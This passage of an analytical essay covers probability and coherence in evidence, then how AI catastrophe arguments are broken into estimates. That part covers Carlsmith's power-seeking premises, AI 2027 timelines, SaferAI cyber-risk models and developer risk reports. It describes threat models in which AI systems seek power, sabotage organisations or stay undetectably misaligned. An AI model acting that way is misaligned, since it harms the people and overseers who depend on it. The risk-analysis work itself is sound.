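Each participant in the forecasting experiments saw only one version of a question, so the results don't show which estimate was wrong. People who read only about a flood may not have thought of an earthquake. If so, their estimate of 2.2% was too low, and the earthquake scenario was a useful reminder. A forecaster who still believes the 0.47% estimate for the combined scenario after thinking it over should raise her estimate for the suspension alone to at least that figure.

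Other experiments showed each person both statements. The best-known one is about Linda, a fictional woman who cared about social justice as a student. Of 142 students, 85% thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this the conjunction fallacy. The rate was lower when students chose which statement to bet on (56%) and when graduate students with training in statistics rated each statement (36%).

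Ralph Hertwig and others objected that people may not understand "probability" and "and" as researchers intend. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, therefore asked 1,032 people to estimate how many out of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. The average estimate was 10 for bank tellers and 19 for bank tellers and feminists, or 20 with the less ambiguous wording "bank tellers and are feminists". But the effect disappeared with a second character, James, the rebellious son of two artists. People estimated 18 Republicans and 15 Republicans who were also artists. So detail can make a claim more convincing, but it doesn't always.

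Researchers still disagree about what causes the conjunction effect. Maguire, Moser and colleagues (2018), in *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, found that the effect shrank when they removed people's subjective uncertainty. *A unified account of the conjunction fallacy by coherence* (2019) proposes that coherence explains the effect, which would mean that people are in effect answering a different question from the one about probability. Trpin and Hartmann, in *Explaining the Conjunction Fallacy*, reply that this approach has some counterintuitive consequences in untested situations.

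### Details that come with evidence

The conjunction rule applies when comparing a longer and a shorter story on the same evidence. In an investigation, a new detail often comes with new evidence, which can make the longer story more probable than the shorter one was before that evidence.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives an example in which Jane says that Tweety is a bird and Carl says that Tweety can't fly. These claims fit together badly until Rick says that Tweety is a penguin. To add numbers, suppose that Tweety is one of 100 animals in a zoo: 8 penguins, 2 other flightless birds, 40 birds that fly and 50 other animals that don't. Each person independently makes their report with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false.

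| | Before any report | After Jane and Carl | After Rick as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweety is a bird that can't fly | 10% | 31% | 60% |
| Tweety is a penguin | 8% | 25% | 57% |

The penguin is less probable than the flightless bird in every column, as the conjunction rule requires. But the penguin story with three reports behind it, at 57%, is more probable than the flightless bird story with two, at 31%. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that coherence is no sign of truth, because a detail that explains the others makes a story more coherent but less probable. Luc Bovens and Erik Olsson replied in 2002 with an example like the penguin. Their reply doesn't help the lawyer who guesses at a motive, because a guess adds no evidence.

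### Measuring coherence

Philosophers have proposed many ways to calculate coherence from probabilities. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, from 1999, compares the probability that two claims are both true with what it would be if they were independent:

Shogenji coherence = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

A result of 1 means the claims are independent, and a result above 1 means each makes the other more probable. For longer stories, the analyst divides the probability of the whole story by the product of the probabilities of its parts.

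The overlap measure, which David Glass and Olsson proposed in 2002, divides the probability that both claims are true by the probability that at least one is:

overlap = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

It ranges from 0, when the claims can't both be true, to 1, when they are always true together.

The measures can give conflicting results. Adding the claim about the penguin to Jane's and Carl's claims raises the Shogenji coherence from 0.33 to 3.3 but lowers the overlap from 0.10 to 0.08. A new claim can never raise the overlap, which is a serious defect if explanations are supposed to make a story more coherent. Jakob Koscholke, Michael Schippers and a colleague published a version of the overlap measure without this defect in 2019.

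The overlap measure and Shogenji's measure also differ in how they treat specific claims. Suppose there are ten equally likely suspects. If two witnesses both name John, Shogenji's measure is 10, but if both say "John, Paul or Mary", it is 3.3. The overlap is 1 in both cases. Olsson suggested that the overlap measures how much people agree, while Shogenji's measure captures how striking their agreement is.

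Günther and Friedrich point out that, by Shogenji's formula, the prior of a whole story equals its coherence multiplied by the priors of its parts. An estimate of the whole story's prior therefore already includes its coherence. Coherence also doesn't favour a story over an equally coherent rival. In the Simonshaven case, Günther and Friedrich consider the story that Ed killed his wife about as coherent as the story that a madman killed her. They prefer the first because husbands kill their wives much more often than madmen jump out of bushes to attack people.

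### Two events and two witnesses

A small calculation separates what coherence adds through the prior from what it adds through the reports. Two events each have a prior probability of 0.1. One witness reports the first event, and another independently reports the second. Each witness reports their event with probability 0.8 if it happened and 0.2 if it didn't.

| | Events tend to occur together | Events are independent |
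|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of both events | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Shogenji coherence | 8 | 1 |
| Overlap | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Probability of both after the reports | 0.55 | 0.09 |

The last row comes from a formula in Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*. Let a₀ be the prior probability that every claim in the story is true, a₁ that exactly one is false, a₂ that exactly two are false, and so on. Let x be the probability of a report if the event didn't happen, divided by its probability if it did, here 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Then

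P(all true | all reports) = a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + …)

For the connected events, this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.04 × 0.25 + 0.88 × 0.0625) ≈ 0.55.

Most of the difference between 0.55 and 0.09 comes from the prior odds, which are 8.6 times as high for the connected story as for the unconnected one. The reports multiply the odds by 14.2 for the connected story and by 10.4 for the unconnected one, which widens the gap by a factor of only about 1.4.

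The reports count for more when the events are connected. If a story of connected events is false, probably neither event happened, so both witnesses were mistaken. With unconnected events, it is more likely that only one witness was. To see this effect alone, take two independent events with priors of 0.283 each, so that the prior of both is again 0.08. The same reports raise the probability of both to 0.37, compared with 0.55 for the connected events.

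The connection also raises the probability of each event taken separately. The first witness's report raises the probability of the first event from 10% to 31%. The second witness's report then raises it to 59% if the events are connected, but leaves it at 31% if they are not. Vlek built this transfer of support between connected events into her scenario networks.

Agreement between witnesses adds no support if they are just as likely to report an event that didn't happen as one that did. In that case x is 1 and the formula returns the prior of 0.08. The philosopher Laurence BonJour claimed in 1985 that agreement between independent witnesses could justify belief even if no witness had any credibility alone. C. I. Lewis had thought that each witness needed at least a little credibility, and later proofs by Michael Huemer and Olsson support Lewis, at least on the standard definition of independence.

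### No measure always tracks the truth

If coherence were a general sign of truth, the more coherent of two stories should be the more probable one whenever independent witnesses of equal reliability tell them. In 2003, Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved that no measure can guarantee this if it ranks all stories and depends only on the probabilities of their contents. Their later paper shows why, using two stories of three claims each:

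| | Story 1 | Story 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All three claims true | 5% | 5% |
| Exactly one false | 30% | 20% |
| Exactly two false | 10% | 70% |
| All three false | 55% | 5% |
| Probability after reports from good witnesses (x = 0.1) | 61% | 65% |
| Probability after reports from poor witnesses (x = 0.5) | 17% | 15% |

Good witnesses rarely make two mistakes, so the main danger is that a single claim is false. This is more likely in Story 1, so Story 2 deserves more belief when the witnesses are good. Poor witnesses often make two mistakes, which makes Story 2 less believable than Story 1. A measure that depends only on the stories' contents must rank them the same way whoever tells them, so its ranking will be wrong for either good or poor witnesses.

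The problem doesn't arise when the stories being compared have only two claims each and the same prior probability as a whole. For longer stories, Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that any two stories can be ranked by coherence. Hartmann and Bovens (2005) replace the single coherence score with a vector of several components.

Olsson's *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005) gave a different proof, in which people are unsure how reliable witnesses are and learn about this from the witnesses' reports. For example, two witnesses might independently name John as the culprit. Each either knows who did it or picks a suspect at random, and all the suspects are equally likely to be guilty.

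| Number of suspects | Shogenji coherence | John's guilt if each witness has a 10% chance of knowing | John's guilt if each has a 50% chance of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 60% | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 33% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 93% | 99.9% |

Going from two suspects to ten makes the agreement more striking, but it makes John's guilt less probable when the witnesses rarely know who is guilty and more probable when they often do. Olsson proved that every measure of coherence fails in this way unless it gives agreeing witnesses the same score whatever the probabilities are. The overlap measure avoids the problem only because its score here is always 1, so it doesn't distinguish between two suspects and ten.

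A defender of coherence can object that the comparison is unfair. The probability of John's guilt started at 50% with two suspects and at 10% with ten, so the agreement hardly changed it in the first case and more than tripled it in the second. This is a good objection to Olsson's proof, but Bovens and Hartmann's example keeps the prior of the whole story fixed and still produces a reversal. Jonah Schupbach and others would hold more things equal. Meijs and Douven also suggest ways around both proofs in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence* (2007). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that if enough is held fixed, coherence leads to truth by definition.

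Others accept the proofs but doubt that they matter much in practice. Staffan Angere ran computer simulations in which the more coherent set of claims was usually more probable, for almost all the established measures of coherence. This makes coherence a reasonable rule of thumb when nobody can calculate the probabilities. Lydia McGrew would look instead at whether the evidence as a whole supports a hypothesis, which matters more to a court than whether the contents of the reports support one another.

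### Measures for whole narratives

These measures are awkward for the long stories lawyers deal with. Urbaniak (2017), in *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding*, considers two opposing views of how courts should decide. Classical legal probabilism would convict whenever the probability of guilt exceeds a threshold, whereas the narration view has courts compare competing accounts of what happened. Urbaniak expresses the narration view in Bayesian terms instead of choosing between the two. *Narration in judiciary fact-finding* (2018) develops this approach.

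*Measuring coherence with Bayesian networks* (Kowalewska and Urbaniak, 2023) examines the coherence of the narratives themselves. Several earlier measures average how strongly each group of claims in a story supports each other group. A story with ten claims has about 57,000 such pairings. An average can also hide a fatal flaw in an otherwise coherent story, such as Jane leaving both by car and on foot. Kowalewska and Urbaniak use the structure of a Bayesian network to avoid averaging over every pairing, and they give special importance to the weakest links.

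They report that their measure performs better than its predecessors on some philosophical examples and on the Sally Clark case, which they discuss at greater length. Such examples can show whether a score matches a sensible person's view of a story, but not whether high-scoring stories are more often true. An analyst who has the network can also calculate the story's probability directly. The score is therefore most useful for finding a weak link that needs more evidence.

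A drop in coherence can also be a sign that something has gone wrong, even if the reasoner can't tell what. In *Coherence as a Constraint on Scientific Inquiry*, Trpin and Justin simulate agents, some of whom treat a drop this way. Simulations of this kind show that checking coherence before accepting new evidence makes beliefs more accurate when the evidence is noisy or the agents' starting beliefs are accurate. The check makes beliefs less accurate when the evidence is systematically misleading, because the false reports fit together.

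### Agreement, collusion and invention

Agreement between witnesses is strong evidence only if they didn't influence each other. If the second witness in the two-event example reports whatever fits the first witness's statement, the probability that both connected events happened drops from 55% to 25%.

Even a small chance of collusion can make agreement between witnesses much weaker evidence. In the earlier example with 1,000 suspects, each witness has a 10% chance of knowing the culprit. If the witnesses are certainly independent, their agreement makes John's guilt 93% probable. If there is a 5% chance that they agreed beforehand to name someone picked at random, the probability falls to 16%. Two independent witnesses who don't know the answer would almost never pick the same name out of 1,000, so collusion becomes a serious possibility once they agree. With only two suspects, the same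 5% chance hardly matters, because the witnesses were likely to agree by luck anyway.

Striking agreement is therefore evidence of truth when the witnesses had no contact and no common source, and each had some chance of knowing the facts. If they could have talked, an investigator learns more by finding out whether they did than by looking for more points of agreement. Small differences between their accounts can even make them more credible. If honest witnesses match on every detail in 10% of cases and rehearsed ones in 80%, a perfect match favours rehearsal by 8 to 1. Asylum officials have the same reason to be wary of a very consistent account.

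A story by a single author needs still more care, because the author can choose parts that fit together. A detective who knows about Adam's debts and his key can easily write a coherent account of the theft, and would probably have succeeded even if Adam were innocent. The calculation with two witnesses applies to such a story only if separate evidence supports each part, such as a bank statement for the debts and a neighbour who saw Adam at the back door.

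## How are arguments about AI catastrophe broken into scenarios and estimates?

There are no records or eyewitnesses of a catastrophe that hasn't happened, so people who think AI could cause one usually start from a threat model, a scenario of how an AI system could lead to a specified harm. Many then divide the scenario into steps and estimate the probability of each.

### Carlsmith's six premises

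The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who published *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. His argument is about AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or business strategy. They also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He estimated the probability of each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

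| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that look attractive but would seek power if deployed | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
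| This is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

All six inputs are Carlsmith's judgements, and he asked readers to treat them as tentative. The lowest and highest inputs he considered plausible gave results of about 1% and 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his overall estimate had risen above 10%, but he left the six inputs unchanged. A reader who now considers the first premise certain and keeps the other five inputs gets 7.9%.

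Reviewers of his draft disagreed much more widely. One gave six figures that multiply to 3.5%, while another used three steps and arrived at more than 77%. A group of superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put the probability that all six premises are true at 1%. They gave the last three premises 25%, 5% and 40%, which multiply to 0.5%. Even if the first three were certain, the product would be only half their overall answer. A group's figures don't have to multiply exactly, but we would also expect this mismatch if people give lower answers when they go step by step.

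Carlsmith's own figures for those three premises multiply to 25%, about fifty times as high. The main disagreement is therefore about what happens once dangerous systems are in use. He later said that the superforecasters had not changed his mind much.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026), one of the original reviewers, challenges the reasoning behind the figures. The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that agents with very different goals would all find power useful. Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe needs a strong version of this thesis, and that none of the leading defences establishes one that is strong enough. If he is right, he has undercut a reason for expecting AI to seek power, but not shown that it won't. How far the total probability should fall depends on what other reasons remain. For example, lowering the probability of the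 third premise from 40% to 10% would reduce the total to 1.3%.

### Do many steps make the total too low?

In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination, and gave him a 2% chance. A 52% chance at each stage would produce that figure. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers Silver's article a clear case of what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, and in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* he recommends never reasoning this way. Trump won the nomination, but that doesn't prove 2% was the wrong estimate, since events with that probability happen one time in fifty. Still, Carlsmith accepts that estimates like his own could go wrong in three ways.

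One danger is that people don't fully imagine the earlier steps having come true. Suppose we don't know whether advanced AI is hard to control, and consider both answers equally likely. If it is hard, each of two steps towards catastrophe has a probability of 0.9. If it is easy, each has a probability of 0.1. Each step by itself then has a probability of 0.5, and multiplying gives 0.25. The correct joint probability is

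0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

because the first step, if it happens, is evidence that control is hard. The second step should therefore get 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. With six such steps, multiplying the separate probabilities gives 1.6%, when the correct answer is 27%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related point about models in which disaster requires several layers of protection to fail. He argues that because of how the layers are related, someone with no view either way should put the probability of disaster higher than it first appears.

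People may also be reluctant to call any step nearly certain. Suppose an analyst divides a claim with a probability of 90% into 24 steps. If she gives each step 95%, the total falls to 29%. She would have to give each step about 99.6% to get back to 90%. *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* applies the same objection to pessimists. Some of them say that two dozen things will change between when people can still correct an AI's failures and when a failure is fatal, so humanity is unlikely to get through all of them safely. This argument also has many steps, so it could make survival look too improbable.

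The remaining danger is that the list omits a route to catastrophe. Carlsmith calls his 5% a lower bound even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking scenarios that don't fit his premises. He doesn't count catastrophes caused by people misusing AI. If the omitted routes together had a 5% probability, independent of his 5%, the total would be nearly 10%.

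Carlsmith defends his method by saying that some outcomes need many things to go wrong, and that a short argument can hide this. He also points out that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. An undivided story can mislead too, since people tend to overrate detailed scenarios. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and another about avoiding catastrophe, and both again implied a risk of about 5%. This agreement is only weakly reassuring, because he deliberately kept his numbers consistent. Giving the different versions to different people would be a better test.

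Multiplying the probabilities is valid if each one takes the earlier steps into account. The mistake in the two-step example was using 0.5 instead of 0.82.

### Shared and uncertain inputs

An analyst can avoid that mistake by including the shared uncertainty as a separate variable in the model. The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) mapped the disputed questions behind different views of AI risk, with links showing which answers affect others. In such a map, "is AI hard to control?" would point to both steps, and the calculation would give 0.41 without anyone having to estimate the 0.82. Two people who disagree about the total can also trace their disagreement back to an early question. The map doesn't resolve that question, and every extra link needs more conditional probabilities. The thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* uses Carlsmith's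 premises as its example of an argument that suits formal modelling, and explores automating that modelling.

Another approach treats the probabilities as uncertain. In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates puts the risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%. The calculation produces a spread of possible risks, and Bates concludes that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

The overall risk estimate depends on how one averages the possible values. Suppose the risk is either 50% or 0.1%, with equal probability. The ordinary average is about 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives only 3%. In the comments on *Dissolving AI Risk*, one reader asked what could justify using a geometric mean over possible worlds. Another considered it a good default, with exceptions, for combining the forecasts of equally qualified people. Both have a point. Two forecasters who disagree might reasonably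 settle on 3%, but someone who thinks she is equally likely to be in either world should put the probability of catastrophe at about 25%.

Uncertainty about the steps can't lower that ordinary average by itself. The average of the product of the steps' probabilities equals the product of their averages if the probabilities vary independently, and is higher if they rise and fall together, as in the example with 0.41. Bates's claim about which kind of world is more likely can still be correct, and it may help people decide what to investigate.

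### AI 2027

A scenario can also have dates instead of probabilities. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop. Kokotajlo introduced it by saying that the team was highly uncertain and hoped the story would "rhyme with reality". Such a story is unlikely to come true in every detail, so the team measures how fast real events are progressing compared with the story.

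The team also forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company that had expected slower progress from the start, describes how the team moved towards FutureSearch's later dates during 2025 and then largely moved back. In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), the team complained that newspapers had misreported these changes.

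Their forecasts originally relied on the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, they admit that this method has huge weaknesses. It isn't clear what task length corresponds to an Automated Coder, and people disagree about how sharply growth in task length will accelerate, which can change the forecast enormously. They now prefer to estimate how much AI speeds up programmers. In the simplest version, the speed-up minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's inputs are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of 5 months and a required speed-up of 20. The speed-up minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is about May 2028.

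The answer depends heavily on these inputs. With Kokotajlo's rough lower bound of 1.04 for today's speed-up, the wait is 44 months, until 2030. A survey of staff at the AI company Anthropic gave a speed-up of 4, and the team derived a doubling time of about 3.5 months from such surveys. With those two figures, the wait is nine months.

Kokotajlo was struck that three forecasting methods gave him nearly the same date. But he chose the inputs for all three, and he and his co-authors concede that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. One co-author, Brendan Halstead, thought the model too confident and lowered its 70% probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. The forecasts also now assume that only technical limits slow progress, so they leave out government intervention.

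The August update estimates that the real world is moving at 70–90% of the story's pace. At 75%, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The percentage depends on which measures the team includes, and some of the story's events haven't happened. For instance, the team sees no sign that China has merged its AI projects. The grading also tests the early chapters, which are mostly about capabilities, so it provides little evidence so far about the later steps from capable AI to catastrophe, where Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagree most.

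### Modelling a cyberattack

Cybercrime is easier to model than a takeover by AI, because criminals already attack computers and some of the losses are on record. A team led by the research organisation SaferAI developed a general method, which Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each scenario, they calculate

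expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

The probability of success is also a product, with one factor for each step the attackers must complete, such as getting into a network and running malicious software there. Each factor is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the previous one did.

Suppose 100 gangs each make 20 attempts a year. Each attempt requires three steps, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, and a success causes $200,000 of damage. The expected damage is $20 million a year. Now suppose AI increases the number of gangs and each step's probability by a fifth, and the attempts per gang and the damage per success by a quarter. The expected damage more than triples to $64.8 million a year, although no single input rose by more than 25%. On the logarithmic scale that Murray and colleagues use to divide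 up such an increase, the higher step probabilities together account for 47% of it.

To get real inputs, the team first used threat reports and past cases to estimate each factor for attackers without AI. They then asked how each estimate would change if the attackers had an AI that could solve a particular task from one of two benchmarks. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real software flaws. Nine cybersecurity experts answered for one scenario, a ransomware attack on small and medium-sized firms. With ten factors and five levels of task difficulty, each expert had up to 50 questions to answer. For each question, they gave a best guess, a range and their confidence in the range, then discussed and revised their answers. For the other eight scenarios, the team had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented experts, and one human expert looked for implausible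 answers.

A Bayesian network connects the benchmark scores to the factors. The program repeatedly picks an expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and calculates the damage. Keeping each expert's answers together preserves some of the shared uncertainty. If one expert gives each of two steps a probability of 0.9 and another gives each 0.1, this procedure produces a joint probability of 0.41, whereas averaging the experts' answers for each step first would produce 0.25.

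In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, they reduced it. Claude's written reasons were that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, but part of the reduction came from the method. The program calculates the average of an unbounded quantity such as money from its lowest value a, most likely value m and highest value b:

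average = (a + 4m + b) / 6

If the most likely value is 10 and the limits are 1 and 100, the average is 23.5. Narrowing the limits to 5 and 20 lowers the average to 10.8, even though the most likely value is still 10. Claude often gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which were made without AI, and this lowered the expected damage.

In the ransomware scenario, Claude's probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were up to 70% lower. The experts' figures implied a much larger increase in total risk than Claude's, in places more than ten times as large. The experts also made odd judgements, such as when one put a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently overlooking that baseline.

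This comparison shows whether Claude can stand in for the experts, but not whether either is right. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They also give unlisted routes to success zero probability and leave out entirely new kinds of attack, which makes the total too low. Leaving out improved defences could make it too high.

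### Many narrow questions or one broad one?

In response to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the team's online summary, a reader called Fabien argued that experts would do better if someone described the AI system and asked them directly to estimate the yearly damage. If an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals will try it, and victims who lose enough money will improve their defences. A model with independent factors misses both effects, which an expert can allow for in a single answer. Fabien added that experts who agree on every narrow question but not on the total must disagree about the model, which the organisers chose for them.

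The team replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that a broad question may leave each of them imagining a different scenario. They cited older research in which breaking a question down improved people's estimates. A single total also wouldn't show defenders which step to block. But they conceded that multiplying the answers might erase the advantage of narrow questions, and they hope to collect both kinds of estimate and use the broad ones to calibrate the narrow ones. That seems the right plan, since a large gap between the two, like the one in the superforecasters' answers to Carlsmith's premises, would show that either the model or the experts' overall view is incomplete.

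SaferAI uses the history of nuclear power to answer people who say the numbers are too uncertain to be worth publishing. In 1975, the American nuclear regulator published the first systematic estimate of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked it, and in 1979 the regulator partly rejected the findings. But the study had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 began with such faults.

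In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out that engineers can combine the failure rates of a power system's parts, but nobody can divide a neural network into parts this way, and the network may also fail in new ways. Their version of the nuclear method therefore uses broad bands instead of exact probabilities. Assessors start from a system's capabilities, its knowledge and what its surroundings allow it to do, and trace paths from these to harms in society. They use test results and expert judgement to put each path into a band for likelihood and a band for severity, and write down their assumptions. A workbook then combines the results into a report card.

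Murray and colleagues summarise the suggested calculation of likelihood as the probability that a dangerous capability exists, times the probability that someone misuses it, times the probability that the misuse causes harm. If each probability is between 1% and 10%, the result is between one in a million and one in a thousand. Using ranges makes the uncertainty clear, but the resulting range may be too wide to help someone decide whether to release a system.

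For loss of control, SaferAI is working on a more qualitative approach. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) instead combines warning signs in the behaviour of 13 leading AI models into one measure of risk. The models' scores differ systematically in ways that capability alone doesn't explain. The measure could help developers decide what to fix in a particular model, but nobody can yet compare the scores with actual cases of lasting loss of control.

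### Forecasts in 2026

Other researchers skip the steps and ask people for the final probability. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June in which experts considered a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. These are the median estimates for one related to AI:

| By the end of | If AI progress is slow up to 2030 | If it is rapid |
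|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

This design keeps one scenario question, the speed of progress, and leaves the rest to the forecasters. Someone who thinks only these two speeds are possible and gives rapid progress a 40% chance should put the risk by 2100 at 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2% = 5.2%. The result is similar to Carlsmith's, but he was estimating the risk of permanent disempowerment by an earlier date, rather than the risk of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Either event could happen without the other.

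MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who gave each of 18 kinds of risk, out of 24, at least a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes within five years. The probability of at least one catastrophe also depends on how the risks are related. If the 18 were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, it would be 85%. If they would all happen in the same circumstances, it would be only 10%. Shared causes make it more probable that every step of one scenario happens, but less probable that at least one of several scenarios does.

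People also disagree when they estimate the probability directly. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 22 people with opposing views. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The researchers had the groups look together for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

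Cybercrime losses provide an earlier check on some forecasts. Losses reported to the FBI were nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expect $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. SaferAI's models also estimate this kind of damage, so a predicted tenfold rise that never appeared in the yearly losses would be evidence against them.

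## Which combination suits AI safety arguments that pair a threat story with numbers?

A company has to decide whether to release a new AI model long before yearly losses can show whether a forecast about cybercrime was right. Nobody wants to test a forecast of catastrophe by waiting to see whether it happens. Developers therefore publish arguments that the risk is acceptable, and outsiders look for weak points in them.

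### How developers argue now

Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* covers four threat models: sabotage by a model that an organisation relies on, research that AI speeds up dangerously, known chemical or biological weapons, and new ones. For each, Anthropic describes how the harm could happen, presents test results and safeguards, and gives a verdict in words. It calls the risk from automated research "very low" and the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". It also distinguishes the risk its own models add from the risk if every developer behaved as Anthropic does. If rival models give the same help, the first can be small while the second is large.

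Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its section on misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers didn't intend, as a numbered argument with eight main claims, up from four in February. One claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" to have gone unnoticed. Four supporting claims each call this "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The stronger conclusion makes sense if the four lines of evidence are largely independent. If one blind spot could undermine all four, together they support little more than the best one does alone. Verbal labels can't show whether the lines of evidence are independent.

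OpenAI is moving towards safety cases, the structured arguments from evidence that other safety-critical industries use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes rigour harder to achieve than in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes safeguards for three stages. The company isolates models during research, tests and monitors them while staff use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. A model needs a review before it moves to the next stage.

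Critics object that the standards are vague. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 allowed the release of highly capable models once their risks were "sufficiently minimized". *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* complains that companies promise to resume work when risk reaches "an acceptable level" without defining that level in numbers. In one test, expert teams used Anthropic's newest model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but rated no team's report above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for new weapons. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed, but wanted to know what result would have changed the decision.

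### Novices and biological harm

One threat model is enough to show what each method adds. In this story, a person with little scientific training gets help from an AI model, succeeds at laboratory work that would otherwise have defeated them, and uses the result to hurt many people. Two controlled trials bear on the middle of the story:

| | Written plan | Laboratory work |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a plan in two days | Complete a core set of three tasks within eight weeks |
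| Result without AI | Average score of 25% | 5 of 76 people succeeded (6.6%) |
| Result with AI | Average score of 63% | 4 of 77 people succeeded (5.2%) |

Anthropic reports the first trial, in which people used its model Claude Opus 4 with the safeguards removed. In the second, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models without safety filters. Claude Opus 4 was among those models, so weaker AI can't easily explain why the second result is so much less alarming. Writing a good plan is a different skill from carrying one out, and everyone in the written trial still made critical errors.

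The laboratory trial leaves open the possibility that AI helps novices. Novices who had it got further at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the data and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the core set of tasks that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to join the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, since models and people's skill in using them keep improving.

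Anthropic later became more worried. It has applied stronger safeguards since Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out the danger. In September 2026, it judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, a level of capability it calls CB-1. It judged with "some uncertainty" that the model fell short of CB-2, the higher level, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons.

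The applications that follow are an illustration, not a risk assessment. They use published figures and leave a gap where none exist.

### As a story tested by arguments

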